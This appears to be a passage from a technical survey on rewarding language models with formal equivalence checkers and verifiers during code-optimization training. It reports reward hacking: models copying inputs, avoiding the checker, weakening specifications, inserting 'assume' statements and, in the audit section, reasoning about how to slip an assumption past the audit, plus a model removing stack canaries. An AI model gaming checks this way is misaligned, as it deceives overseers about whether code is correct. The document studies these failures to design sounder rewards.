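Researchers first used solver-based checkers such as Alive2 for the simpler job of filtering code that a model had already written. They have since begun to train models on the checkers' verdicts, because a check often takes less than a second, which is fast enough to score many candidates at every training step.

### Filtering finished code

In an early example, *LLM-Vectorizer* (Taneja, Laird and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to vectorize 149 short loops, so that one instruction would handle eight array elements. It tested each new version on random arrays, then used Alive2 to check the ones that passed.

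Given up to 100 attempts per loop, GPT-4 wrote versions of 125 loops that passed the tests. Alive2 proved 57 of these equivalent to the originals, refuted 37 and left 31 undecided, so at least 37 of the 125 (about 30%) were wrong. In one of the refuted cases, the original loop read an array only when a condition failed, while GPT-4's version read eight elements of it on every pass. The extra reads could trigger undefined behaviour, which the random tests missed.

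The proofs are also limited because Taneja and colleagues assumed that the arrays don't overlap and that the number of passes is a multiple of the vector width, and they checked only one pass of the vectorized loop. Even with these simplifications, Alive2 alone proved only 26 loops. The other 31 proofs needed extra preparation, such as unrolling the loop in the C source or checking each array position separately.

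A compiler can use these verdicts without trusting the model. It keeps the new code if the checker proves it equivalent to the original, and otherwise returns the original. On this benchmark, it would keep 57 new loops and leave 92 unchanged. This filter blocks wrong code but doesn't improve the model. Training on the verdict is meant to make the model better at writing code that passes.

### A reward built on Alive2

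In *LLM-VeriOpt*, Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate and then improve on instcombine, the LLVM pass that makes small local simplifications. They took C and C++ programs from the LLVM and GCC test suites, compiled them without optimization, ran instcombine on the result, and split both versions into single functions. They kept a before-and-after pair only if Alive2 could prove the change correct and the code was short enough for the model. This left 34,190 training pairs. They built a separate test set of 4,386 functions the same way.

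Training produced four models in turn:

1. Model Zero learned directly from the reward below. It was a poor optimizer, but its mistakes and Alive2's error messages became training examples.
2. The warm-up model learned by imitation. Some examples went straight to LLVM's answer, while others showed a wrong attempt, Alive2's message and then the right answer.
3. Model-Correctness continued from there with GRPO, the method that compares each candidate's reward with the rest of its group.
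4. Model-Latency continued with a new reward for speed.

The basic reward is:

r = t(1 + a(1 + m)) + b

- t is 1 if the output follows the required format, and 0 otherwise.
- a is 1 if Alive2 proves the new code correct, and 0 otherwise.
- m is 1 if the new code is identical to instcombine's output, and 0 otherwise.
- b is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the text resembles instcombine's output. It uses BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts the short sequences of words two texts share.

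Four correctly formatted candidates might score as follows:

| Candidate | a | m | b | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to instcombine's output | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| New version, proved | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Unchanged copy of the input | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| New version, not proved | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

A proved candidate scores at least 2 and an unproved one at most 2, so unproved code can't outscore proved code through resemblance alone.

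### Why copying the input pays

Every program is equivalent to itself, so if the reward were 1 for a proof of equivalence and 0 otherwise, a model could always earn 1 by returning its input unchanged. A model that tried a real change and succeeded with probability p would average only p, so training would push it towards returning the input unchanged.

The similarity score doesn't fix this by itself. With the numbers in the table, an attempt earns 2.6 if Alive2 proves it and 1.9 if not, while a copy always earns 2.5. Trying pays off on average only if

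1.9 + 0.7p > 2.5

which requires p to be above about 86%. The untrained model was far below that. Of the 1,896 outputs that were not copies, Alive2 proved 720, or 38%.

If a successful attempt earns 4.0 with the bonus for matching instcombine exactly, trying has a higher expected reward than not trying once p exceeds about 29%. But this bonus teaches the model to reproduce an existing compiler pass, and it only works if somebody already has the right answers.

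For the last model, Fang and colleagues dropped the comparison with instcombine and rewarded speed. If u is the old code's estimated running time divided by the new code's, the reward is:

0, if Alive2 does not prove the new code or u ≤ 1

min(1, (u − 1)/(U − 1))^γ, otherwise

U is the speedup at which the reward stops growing, and it was set so that instcombine reached it on a fifth of the training functions. The exponent γ is greater than 1, which favours large speedups. With U = 3 and γ = 2, for example, code twice as fast earns 0.25 and code three times as fast earns 1.

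A copy of the original code has u = 1 and gets zero reward, the same as a failed attempt. The model therefore loses no reward by attempting a change instead of copying, and the filter can restore the original code whenever an attempt fails.

### What the model learned

| Output on the test functions | Untrained model | Model-Correctness | Model-Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 73.2% | 89.5% | 89.9% |
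| Proved, but a copy of the input | 56.8% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Proved and changed | 16.4% | 88.2% | 88.4% |
| Refuted | 4.2% | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Invalid code | 21.1% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Undecided | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Copies of the input account for much of the untrained model's 73.2% score. Only 1.2% of its outputs were faster than the input. Instcombine changed every function in the test set, so a copy was never the best available answer.

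The model had almost stopped copying before the speed reward was added, probably because the warm-up examples and the bonus for exact matches had already taught it to make changes. The speed reward's role was to keep the model from copying again once those incentives were gone.

Model-Latency's code was 2.30 times as fast as the unoptimized code on average, compared with 2.39 times for instcombine. It beat instcombine on 20.1% of functions, lost on 22.6% and tied on the rest. In one function, instcombine's code wrote two zeros to memory and read them back, while the model's code returned 0 directly. Taking the faster version for each function gave a 17% gain over instcombine alone.

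These speedups are less impressive than they sound, for two reasons. Other LLVM passes already make some of the improvements that instcombine misses, so beating one pass doesn't mean beating the compiler. The speeds are also estimated by adding up LLVM's predicted delay for each instruction, and an instruction inside a loop counts once however often it runs. A model could therefore earn a reward by folding repeated instructions into a loop that runs slower. Small local simplifications leave little room for this, but a reward for larger changes would need real timings.

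### How to score an undecided result

The LLM-VeriOpt reward treats an undecided result the same as a refutation, setting the variable *a* to 0 in both cases. Other projects give undecided results a small reward or leave them out.

Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation*, tried both of these alternatives. Their model turns English descriptions into hardware assertions, formal statements about how a circuit must behave. The checker tests whether the model's assertion implies the reference assertion and vice versa. In their GRPO runs, an assertion earned 1 if both implications held, 0.6 if it was weaker than the reference, 0.4 if it was stronger, and 0.15 if it was valid code that the checker could not decide. In another training method, they discarded undecided assertions.

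Suppose a group has two proved candidates, two refuted ones and four undecided ones. GRPO would give them these advantages:

| Treatment of undecided results | Proved | Undecided | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Score 0.15 | +1.71 | −0.44 | −0.82 |
| Leave out of the group | +1.00 | No update | −1.00 |

Scoring undecided results as 0 teaches the model to avoid code that the checker can't handle, even when the code is right. The 0.15 reward reduces this effect but creates a worse problem, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When every other candidate in the group scores 0, a small reward gives the same advantage as a large one. If seven candidates are refuted and the eighth is undecided, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a proved candidate would get in its place. On hard tasks, a model could learn to avoid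 refutation by writing code that the checker doesn't support.

Leaving undecided results out avoids both problems but wastes samples. It is probably the best default when the checker often fails on correct code. Scoring undecided results as 0 makes more sense when the same checker will later filter the model's output, because the filter would discard that code anyway.

### Training only on what the checker can prove

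Only 1.5% of results in LLM-VeriOpt were undecided, partly because Fang and colleagues had removed the functions most likely to cause them. When Lopes and colleagues tested Alive2 on ordinary programs, it left most of the changed functions undecided, so the LLM-VeriOpt figure is weak evidence of how often the method would reach a verdict on typical code.

Removing functions that Alive2 can't model from training loses little, because every candidate for such a function gets the same verdict, which gives GRPO no training signal. The model does lose practice on that kind of code, though, and a compiler that uses Alive2 to filter the model's output would have to return the original code there.

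Instcombine itself sometimes makes changes that Alive2 can prove wrong. Fang and colleagues' selection excluded these too, so the model did not learn to repeat them.

A more lasting effect is that training steers the model away from correct code that the checker can't prove. If a good rewrite always times out, the model will stop producing it. If a team later switches to a better checker, its model might no longer write the rewrites that the new checker could handle.

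### Time per check

A training step has to wait for its slowest check, so the time limit matters more than the average time. With 512 candidates per step and 32 checks running at once, checking can take up to 16 minutes with a one-minute limit, but less than three minutes with a ten-second limit. A short limit should lose few verdicts, because Alive2 returns most of its answers quickly and Lopes and colleagues gained little from a longer limit.

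Simulation is faster and more predictable. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared circuits by running them on random inputs and checked 15 candidates a second with 32 parallel processes, so 512 candidates would take about 34 seconds. Its reinforcement learning ran for 300 steps and took 127 hours on 16 GPUs, or about 25 minutes a step. Adding half a minute to each step would hardly matter, but adding 16 minutes would slow training noticeably.

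### Learning from counterexamples

A verdict tells the model only whether it succeeded, whereas a counterexample also shows how the code fails. Fang and colleagues used this extra information by training Model-Correctness to predict Alive2's response to its own first attempt. The reward for the prediction was:

- 1 if the model and Alive2 both judged the attempt correct;
- 0.5 + 0.5 × BLEU if both judged it wrong, where BLEU compares the model's error message with Alive2's;
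- 0 if they disagreed.

A wrong attempt with an error message that scored 0.4 for similarity would therefore earn 0.7. The model then wrote a final answer, which earned the basic reward. As training went on, the first attempt was right increasingly often. Model-Latency no longer wrote error messages, yet it kept the accuracy.

It is hard to say how much the messages helped. Model Zero, which trained without them, wrote code that Alive2 proved correct for 50.1% of the test functions, against 89.5% for Model-Correctness. But Model-Correctness also went through the warm-up stage, where it had instcombine's answers to imitate. Many of the messages were probably about syntax, too. The untrained model wrote invalid code five times as often as it wrote valid code that Alive2 refuted, and one message that Fang and colleagues print is an error about a name with two definitions.

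A trainer can also save time by storing each counterexample as a test and running it on later candidates for the same function before calling the solver. If the model often repeats a mistake, most of its wrong candidates would fail within milliseconds.

### Rewards from tests

In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) based the reward on tests because no equivalence checker for assembly code could handle their programs. They collected 8,072 C programs, compiled them to assembly with GCC's highest optimization setting, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to make the assembly faster. The programs averaged 130 lines and had about nine tests each. A candidate that failed any test received a reward of 0, and one that passed them all received its speedup as the reward.

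Training raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 61.4% to 95.0%, and the average speedup from 1.10 to 1.46. When Wei and colleagues gave partial credit for passing some of the tests in another run, the average speedup was lower, at 1.38.

Under the main reward, a copy of the original program earns 1, the same as any other correct program that is no faster. Trying a change that would give a speedup of 1.46 is therefore better than copying only if it succeeds more than 68% of the time. The untrained model found no speedup on at least three-quarters of the programs, so many of its correct answers may have been copies or near-copies. Yet after training, at least three-quarters of the programs ran 1.17 times as fast or better. A model may learn to leave programs unchanged when useful changes are hard to find, but here they were apparently common enough for the model to find them.

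Nine tests leave a lot unchecked, even though they ran 96.2% of the lines on average. Wei and colleagues also studied how Claude Opus 4 sped up 200 of these programs. One way was to remove stack canaries, which are values that a program checks to detect overwritten stack memory. Ordinary tests don't trigger this overwriting, so they can't detect the removal. A checker that compared the old and new assembly could detect it if it modelled the overwriting. A checker that worked from the C source would accept the change under refinement, because C leaves such overwriting undefined.

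In *RLSF*, Jha, Jana and colleagues (2024) propose training on feedback from solvers, provers and other symbolic tools, which they describe as sound. For their C++ task, however, the tools are a compiler and a test suite. They call a program functionally correct if it passes all the tests, and explain in a footnote that true equivalence is undecidable. The useful part of their method is that it can apply feedback to particular pieces of the code. A compiler error identifies a line, so training can penalize that line instead of the whole program. A counterexample to equivalence gives only an input on which the code fails, so someone still has to work out which line caused the failure.

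### Self-play with proofs

In *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification*, Poon and Miceli Barone (2026) use verdicts to train a model that judges equivalence. One copy of a 7-billion-parameter model, called Alice, receives a Haskell program and writes a variant. If the variant is supposed to be equivalent, Alice must also write a proof for Liquid Haskell, a tool that checks proofs with an SMT solver. If it is supposed to differ, Alice must supply an input on which the two programs disagree. A second copy, called Bob, receives only the two programs and must classify them as equivalent or not.

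Bob answers about ten times, and the pair's difficulty is:

difficulty = 10 × (1 − share of Bob's answers that are right)

If Bob is right three times out of ten, the difficulty is 7. Alice trains mainly on pairs with a difficulty above 5, while Bob trains on his own correct answers. Filtering by difficulty is another way to solve the do-nothing problem. An unchanged copy is easy to prove equivalent, but it is also easy for Bob to recognize, so it gets a low difficulty and rarely enters Alice's training data.

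Poon and Miceli Barone found reinforcement learning impractical and instead fine-tuned both models on the selected examples. They discarded variants without a valid proof or counterexample, so undecided results never affected training. Bob's accuracy rose by up to 13.3 percentage points on parts of EquiBench, the collection of program pairs in several languages, but by only 0.55 points on new Haskell pairs. Over seven rounds, the average difficulty of Alice's pairs rose from 0.50 to 1.18 out of 10, so most stayed easy.

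The researchers also varied the mix of equivalent and inequivalent pairs. Counterexamples were much easier to collect than equivalence proofs, but the researchers credit the proofs with improving Bob's reasoning. Bob is still a learned judge, so even though proofs made its training labels reliable, its answer on a new pair isn't guaranteed to be correct.

### Hardware design

Hardware ought to be the easiest place to use an equivalence verdict as a reward. Chip designers routinely prove that a revised circuit matches the previous one. A circuit has a fixed number of wires and memory cells, so the proof doesn't have to cover loops of unknown length or data structures of unknown size.

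In this field, "equivalence checking" sometimes means simulation rather than proof. Zhu and colleagues use the term for a check that feeds the same random inputs to the reference circuit and the candidate. The reward is 1 only if the outputs always match and the answer is in the right format. For a circuit without memory, the check runs 100 sequences of 1,000 inputs. If a candidate is wrong for just one value of a 16-bit input, those 100,000 trials would catch the error about 78% of the time. With a 32-bit input, they would miss it more than 99.99% of the time. In circuits with memory, the check still found 62.5% more planted errors than tests written by a language model did.

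*EARL* (Shi and Gao, 2025) comes closer to a reward based on proof. It first checks that the code compiles and that its inputs and outputs have the right names. It then compares the code with a reference circuit using eqy, the equivalence checker of the open-source hardware toolkit Yosys. Code that passes gets the highest reward, and near-misses get slightly less. But Shi and Gao also describe this reward as coming from test results, so it isn't clear how much the model learned from proofs.

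Zou and colleagues ran the clearest test of a formal verdict as the only training signal. GRPO with their checker raised the share of correct assertions on 79 human-written tasks from 70.9% to 74.7%. A second method reached 78.8% by training the model to match a larger model's predictions, using the checker to select and weight the training examples. Without the checker, this method reached 77.2%. The margins of error overlap, so the larger model's guidance probably contributed more than the verdicts did. The checker was reliable, however, as a commercial tool agreed with it on all 144 assertions it had accepted as equivalent.

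Outside training, *ARES* (2026) requires a proof before it gives any reward. Its agent edits a circuit repeatedly to reduce its area, power use and delay. Each version has to pass a long random simulation and a formal equivalence check before the system measures it. The equivalence check compares each version with the original circuit, not the previous version, so small errors can't build up from one edit to the next.

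Most hardware rewards still rely on simulation. *ChipSeek* (2025) rewards lower power, delay and area only after a circuit passes its tests. *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2026) compares against methods that also use tests to check correctness. *VERIRL* (2025) instead trains a reward model to score whether the circuit works. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes the use of language models with equivalence checking as still relatively immature. Many of these tasks start from an English description, but the training data usually includes a reference circuit, so the lack of a reference doesn't explain why equivalence proofs are rarely used as rewards.

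### Database queries and Rust

Database queries suit equivalence rewards because people often rewrite them only to make them faster. *E3-Rewrite* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to rewrite SQL queries and checks equivalence in up to three stages. A formal checker goes first. If it can't decide, a language model judges the pair. If the language model can't decide either, the system runs both queries on sample databases and compares the results. The reward is the same whichever stage finds the queries equivalent.

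Using a learned judge when the formal checker can't decide reduces the number of undecided results, but the model could learn to write queries that the checker can't handle and the judge tends to approve. Running the queries before asking the judge would catch some of these, and giving a higher reward for a proof than for the judge's approval would reduce the incentive to write them.

The full reward adds separate scores for equivalence, running without an error, and the estimated reduction in query cost. With equal weights, a copy of the query earns 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. A correct rewrite that cuts the cost by 30% earns 2.3, but a wrong one that cuts it by 95% earns 1.95, almost as much as the copy. LLM-VeriOpt and SuperCoder avoid this by rewarding speed only when the code passes the correctness check. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) calls such rewards "correctness-gated".

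Xu and colleagues first reward only query validity and equivalence, then add a reward for lower query cost. In the first phase, copying the original query earns the maximum reward, so the reward doesn't favour useful rewrites until the second phase.

A model translating C to Rust can't copy its input, because the output has to be in another language. That should make equivalence a better reward for translation, but proofs like those of Kim and colleagues are still too slow for training. *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a reward that combines the results of running the translated program with a learned score for the model's reasoning.

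### What is still learned or based on similarity

| Reward | What decides correctness | Learned or similarity-based part |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-VeriOpt, before the speed stage | Alive2 | Similarity to instcombine's code and to Alive2's messages |
| LLM-VeriOpt, speed stage | Alive2 | None |
| Zou and colleagues, GRPO | Bounded formal check | None |
| E3-Rewrite | Formal checker, language model or sample databases | The language model's verdicts |
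| SuperCoder | About nine tests | None |
| CodeV-R1 | Random simulation | None |
| VERIRL | Learned reward model | The correctness score itself |
| C-to-Rust translation | Running the program | Score for the reasoning |

SuperCoder and CodeV-R1 show that a reward can have no learned parts and still not be formal. Even when a reward includes a formal verdict, the verdict doesn't always control what the model learns. In the early stages of LLM-VeriOpt, similarity can't lift an unproved candidate above a proved one, but many groups contain no proved candidate. If seven unproved candidates have a similarity of 0.5 and the eighth has 0.9, the eighth gets the full advantage of +2.65 for looking more like instcombine's output. Fang and colleagues included the similarity score because a weak model would otherwise learn nothing from a group of failures. On the hardest functions, the model therefore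 trains on similarity until it first produces a candidate that Alive2 can prove.

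## Rewarding new behaviour against a written specification

A new feature has no reference program, so a formal reward for it depends on a written specification. A verifier tries to prove that the candidate program meets the specification for every allowed input.

### What the verifier has to prove

The function below searches a list for x from position start, and returns the list's length if it doesn't find x. All numbers are whole numbers from 0 up.

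```
find(a, x, start) returns i:
    requires   start <= length(a)
    ensures    i = length(a), or i < length(a) and a[i] = x
    ensures    for every k from start to i - 1, a[k] is not x

    i = start
    while i < length(a):
        invariant  i <= length(a)
        invariant  for every k from start to i - 1, a[k] is not x
        if a[i] = x: return i
        i = i + 1
    return i
```

The "requires" line is a precondition, which every caller must meet. The "ensures" lines are postconditions, which must hold when the function returns. Without the precondition, a caller could pass start = 9 with a list of five items, and the function would return 9, violating the first postcondition. These three lines are the specification. The invariants are part of the proof, so a model may write different ones if they work.

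The verifier splits the proof into obligations and passes them to an SMT solver:

- both postconditions hold wherever the function returns;
- both invariants hold when the loop starts and after every pass;
- all four array reads, one in the code and three in the conditions, stay inside the list;
- the loop ends, which it does because length(a) − i shrinks on every pass.

Any code that calls find adds another obligation, to prove the precondition at that point.

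### Partial credit for partial proofs

With a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns nothing from a group of candidates that all fail, even if some came close to a complete proof. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* presents a reward based on the verifier's error messages, which show how much of the proof is missing. The model works as an agent for up to 20 turns, during which it can run the verifier, read which obligations failed, run the program and submit more than once. It is scored on its best submission.

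For each kind of obligation, the reward takes the share that the candidate meets, then computes a weighted average of these shares. When the model writes code, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety checks 0.5, and invariants and termination 0.25. Suppose a candidate for find leaves one postcondition and one invariant unproved but passes all four safety checks. Leaving termination aside, the calculation is:

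| Obligation | Number | Failed | Share met | Weight | Weight × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postconditions | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Safety checks | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loop invariants | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Total | | | | 1.75 | 1.125 |

The obligation score is 1.125 / 1.75, or about 0.64, where a pass-or-fail reward would give 0.

The real count is stricter than the one in the example. When the model has to write code, the researchers count only obligations that come from the specification, and they fix the count before the model starts. Otherwise the model could add the trivial invariant "true" and earn credit for proving it. In a separate task, annotation repair, the model receives correct code and writes only the invariants and other hints that the verifier needs. Invariants have the highest weight in this task, and the researchers also test the model's proof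 against hidden statements from a finished proof.

### An audit that overrules the verifier

A model could also raise its score by changing what it has to prove. It could delete the second postcondition of find, after which a function that always returned length(a) would pass. Or it could insert an "assume" statement, which makes the verifier accept a claim without proof. An audit of every submission compares the specification with the original clause by clause and searches the program for assumptions, unproved lemmas and instructions for the verifier to skip code.

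The final score is the obligation score, minus 1 for failing the audit, minus 3 for assuming facts, plus 2 for a complete and honest proof. This produces the following order:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Assumed facts | −2 or lower |

In one episode, the model had to complete a proof for a function that removes odd numbers from a list. It submitted an almost empty program, which the verifier accepted. The audit found that the specification was missing, and the submission scored −0.6. On the next turn, the model restored the program, finished the proof and scored 3.

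Another task had a specification that no program could meet, because it required a proof that 1 = 2. The model inserted an assumption, and the verifier reported every obligation as proved. The audit lowered the score to −3. On its next turn, the model considered in its written reasoning whether a differently worded assumption would get past the audit.

Comparing specifications is fairly safe because the original is known. The search for assumptions depends on a list of forbidden constructs, which has to be complete for each language. At the start of training on DafnyBench, 10% to 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on the model's size. By the end, almost none of the largest model's submissions failed. The drop is encouraging, but the failure rate would also fall if a model found a trick that isn't on the list.

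### Results on two benchmarks

DafnyBench is a collection of about 780 mostly short programs that people wrote in Dafny, with specifications and proofs. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, built the other benchmark from 500 real issues in open-source Python projects, taken from the widely used test set SWE-bench Verified. The two research teams overlap. These are the results for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on tasks held out from training:

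| Benchmark and task | Before training | Obligation reward | Pass-or-fail reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, code and proof | 66.1% | 93.5% | 71.0% |
| DafnyBench, annotation repair | 67.4% | 76.7% | 75.2% |
| SWE-Proof, code and proof | 56.3% | 100% | Not reported |
| SWE-Proof, annotation repair | 3.1% | 68.8% | Not reported |

The two DafnyBench runs differed only in the reward, so the 22.5-point gap is good evidence that partial credit helps when the model has to write both code and proof. Partial credit helped much less with annotation repair. A model trained to imitate finished proofs scored 53.2% on code and proof, which was worse than with no training.

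All the trained results are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the checkpoint that did best on the held-out tasks. The 100% is especially uncertain because it may come from a sample of only 32. The held-out set for that task has 109 issues, but every SWE-Proof percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/32.

Part of the gain came from a second model, which the team trained to repair annotations. It rewrites the invariants in each submission, and the better of the original and the rewrite counts. This added 4.8 points on DafnyBench and 12.5 on SWE-Proof. The verifier and the audit check both versions, so the second model can complete a proof for correct code but can't get wrong code accepted. Some of the skill also carried over to Rust, which this training didn't include. The success rate there rose from 17.2% to 36.6%.

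These proofs are fast enough for training. The verifier had 30 seconds per check for Dafny and 90 for the Python tasks, and a time-out counted as a failure. A DafnyBench training step took about an hour on 32 GPUs, and more than half of that time was spent updating the model.

### A proof about one program and a patch to another

In SWE-Proof, the model writes a separate, simplified program for Nagini, a verifier for a typed form of Python, and proves that this program meets the specification. It doesn't prove anything about the project's own code. In one task from the web framework Django, the fix clears an object's identifier after the object is deleted from the database. The Nagini program replaces Django's deletion routine with an axiom, an unproved statement of what the routine does.

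The proof covers the patch only if the patch and the simplified program behave the same, and nobody proves this equivalence. For the official fixes, Ma and colleagues instead compared the two on at least 100,000 generated inputs per task and had language models look for mismatches.

The training team required the agent to submit both a proof and a patch. The reward scored them separately, using the verifier for the proof and the project's withheld tests for the patch. The share of patches that passed the tests rose from 59.6% to a peak of 72.5%, and the share of complete proofs rose from 76.1% to a peak of 88.1% at a different point in training. When 72.5% of patches passed, 87.2% of proofs were complete. That is 79 patches and 95 proofs out of 109, so for at least 16 issues the agent had a complete proof but a patch that failed.

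The gap was wider in the run without the helper model, which ended with 89.9% of proofs complete and 63.3% of patches passing. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* treats the tests as the main measure for this task because only the tests check the patch. It compares runs with and without the helper, so it can't separate how much writing proofs and the test-based reward each improved the patches.

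Even 72.5% may be too high. Ma and colleagues had language models write extra tests for 425 patches by Claude Opus 4.8 that had passed every withheld test. Of these patches, 134 failed at least one extra test that the official fix passed.

Some changes don't suit this kind of specification. Ma and colleagues also tried 266 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which has larger changes. For 22 of them, no specification of the values a function computes could separate the old code from the new. In 16 of those, the change only renamed or moved code, so equivalence checking is a better fit.

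### Who writes the specification

In the training experiments, the specification came with the task. Ma and colleagues measured how much this matters by giving Claude Opus 4.8, since overtaken by newer models, the same 500 issues under different conditions. Without a specification, it resolved 85.0%. With a correct one, it resolved between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on the verifier. Telling the model only which functions to change raised the rate to 88.2%, so some of the gain came from that information. When the model had to write its own specification and verify code against it, the rate stayed between 83.8% and 85.6%.

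A panel of three language models audited specifications that Opus wrote from the issue and the repository. Only 46% to 61% passed. The most common fault, in 37% to 52% of cases, was that the specification covered only part of the required behaviour. A patch could satisfy such a specification without fixing the issue.

The audit also rejected many specifications whose patches passed the tests. On average, it rejected 92.3% of the specifications that came with failed patches and 50.5% of those that came with successful ones. Because about 85% of the patches succeeded, roughly three-quarters of the rejected specifications came with successful patches. Acceptance was a more reliable sign of a successful patch, since about 97% of accepted specifications came with one.

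### Scoring a specification

Training a model to write specifications needs a reward that separates strong ones from weak ones. The verifier alone can't do this, since the postcondition "true" holds for every program. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to write specifications for existing Dafny programs. When they rewarded only the verifier's approval, more specifications passed but their quality fell, because the models left out clauses that were hard to prove.

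They then added a reward for matching or exceeding a reference specification. The model's specification had to allow every input that the reference allowed, and its postconditions had to imply the reference's. With this reward, a 14-billion-parameter model produced specifications that verified for 14.0% of harder programs, up from 8.3%. But the method needs a reference specification for every program and gives no extra credit for improving on it. Most of the references in this project came from another language model, so they could be weak too.

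*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests a specification against wrong answers. It runs the program on an input, replaces the output with an incorrect one, and checks whether the specification rejects the pair. For find on the list 4, 7, 7 with x = 7 and start = 0, the correct answer is position 1. The first postcondition rejects the wrong answer 0 but accepts 2, where there is another 7, and 3, the length of the list. The second postcondition rejects both 2 and 3.

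Half of the reward depends on the share of wrong answers rejected. The other half is for producing readable code (0.05) that compiles (0.15) and verifies (0.30). A specification with only the first postcondition would score 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.67, and one with both would score 1. Specifications that consist only of "true", or that exclude every input, score 0.

One of their examples is a function that reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference specification requires such an item to exist if the function returns "found", but sets no condition for "not found", so it rejected only two of eight wrong answers. A model trained with a reward like that of Yan and colleagues added that the function must return "found" when the first item matches, which raised the count to five. This specification already beat the reference, so improving it further could not increase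 the reward. The model trained on wrong answers wrote a specification that required "found" for a match at any position, which rejected all eight.

Most results were much worse. On the harder programs, the 7-billion-parameter model's specifications rejected 24.3% of wrong answers, up from 18.2%, and 10.4% of the specifications passed verification. Without the verification reward, a smaller model wrote specifications that rejected more wrong answers, but fewer of those specifications were true of the program than before training.

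*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) requires proof that the code satisfies the specification and that the specification allows only the output the code produces. This needs neither a reference specification nor a list of wrong answers, but it is too strict for some good specifications. For example, if a user doesn't care which matching position a search returns, the specification should allow any of them, but this check would reject it.

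None of the three methods compares a specification with what the user wants. SpecRL and VeriEquivBench compare it with the code, so if the code has a bug, the highest-scoring specification describes the bug. Such a specification is useful for documenting old code that people already rely on. For a new feature, a model can write code and a specification that agree with each other and are both wrong. Zeng and colleagues observed this when three models from 2025 wrote both. The best model produced matching pairs on only 2.65% of new problems, and many of those pairs solved a simpler problem than the one requested.

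### Weak specifications in existing benchmarks

People write weak specifications too. Zeng and colleagues examined 50 expert-written Dafny examples. An earlier review had found faults in five of the specifications, and the new check exposed ambiguities or errors in another nine. The team repaired eight of the 14 faulty examples.

They also ran their two-way check on whole benchmarks. In DafnySynthesis, 76% of the specifications passed, compared with 61% in CloverBench and 43% in DafnyBench. These shares probably underestimate the specifications' quality, since some failures may mean only that Dafny couldn't find a proof, and DafnyBench's creators never meant its specifications to determine every output.

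The model proved that its code met the specification for 93.5% of the held-out tasks but, given the DafnyBench figure, many of the specifications may permit programs that behave quite differently from the original. The audit only stops a model from weakening a specification, so it doesn't fix one that was weak from the start.

### Whether a specification is easier to review

A common reply is that people can check the specification themselves because it is much shorter than the code. This is true of some programs. Two lines can state that a sorting function returns the same items in sorted order, while the code for a fast sorting algorithm may take a hundred.

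The sizes of the specifications and code in these benchmarks give less support. In DafnyBench, the median program has 31 lines without proof annotations, and the median specification has 16. In SWE-Proof, the official fix changes a median of 7 lines and a mean of 14.3, while the Nagini version has a mean of 28.8 lines of specification and 21.1 lines of executable code. On average, a reviewer would therefore read about twice as many lines of specification as of patch, in a less familiar notation. To trust the proof, the reviewer would also have to check that the simplified Nagini program matches the patch, and the document explaining the match has a median of 102 lines.

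A specification may save more work when the change is larger. The fixes in SWE-bench Pro change a mean of 145.5 lines, but their Nagini versions model slightly fewer functions than those in SWE-Proof (1.22 per task against 1.41). If their specifications are about as long as SWE-Proof's, they would be about a fifth as long as the patches. They would be shorter partly because they leave out routine edits at many places in the code, which someone would still have to review or test. A team can also save work later by reusing a reviewed specification whenever the code changes but the requirement doesn't.

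Length also matters less than what a reviewer is likely to miss. The most common fault in the specifications that Opus wrote was missing behaviour. To find it, a reviewer has to compare the specification with the original request, because checking whether each line is correct won't reveal what was left out. Zeng and colleagues suggest having a model translate the specification back into ordinary language so that the user can confirm it. The translation is easier to read, but it is also a model's output, and another model judged only 83% of such translations to be accurate.

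## How wrong code can still pass a formal check

A formal check proves a statement about two programs from assumptions about the language and the machine. Wrong code can pass if the statement leaves something out, an assumption is false, or the checker has a bug. The trusted base is everything that must be right for the verdict to be reliable. A reviewer who doubts a verdict can start with the statement, which takes minutes to read, and read the checker's code last.

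### Gaps in the statement

The loop bound is the easiest gap to find, because the checker's settings usually show it. If the checker unrolled a loop whose number of iterations depends on the input, the programs may differ beyond the bound. The faulty formula for the sum of 0 to n − 1 would pass the check at any bound up to 65,536, and one of the LLVM bugs that Alive2 missed needs about as many iterations to appear. Running both programs on a few inputs that take the loop well past the bound catches some of these errors, but ruling them all out requires an invariant or a fixed limit on the number of iterations.

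A precondition that excludes too many inputs is hard to notice because the proof still succeeds, often quickly. One test is to replace the candidate with an obviously wrong program, such as one that always returns 0. If that also passes, the precondition has probably excluded the inputs that matter.

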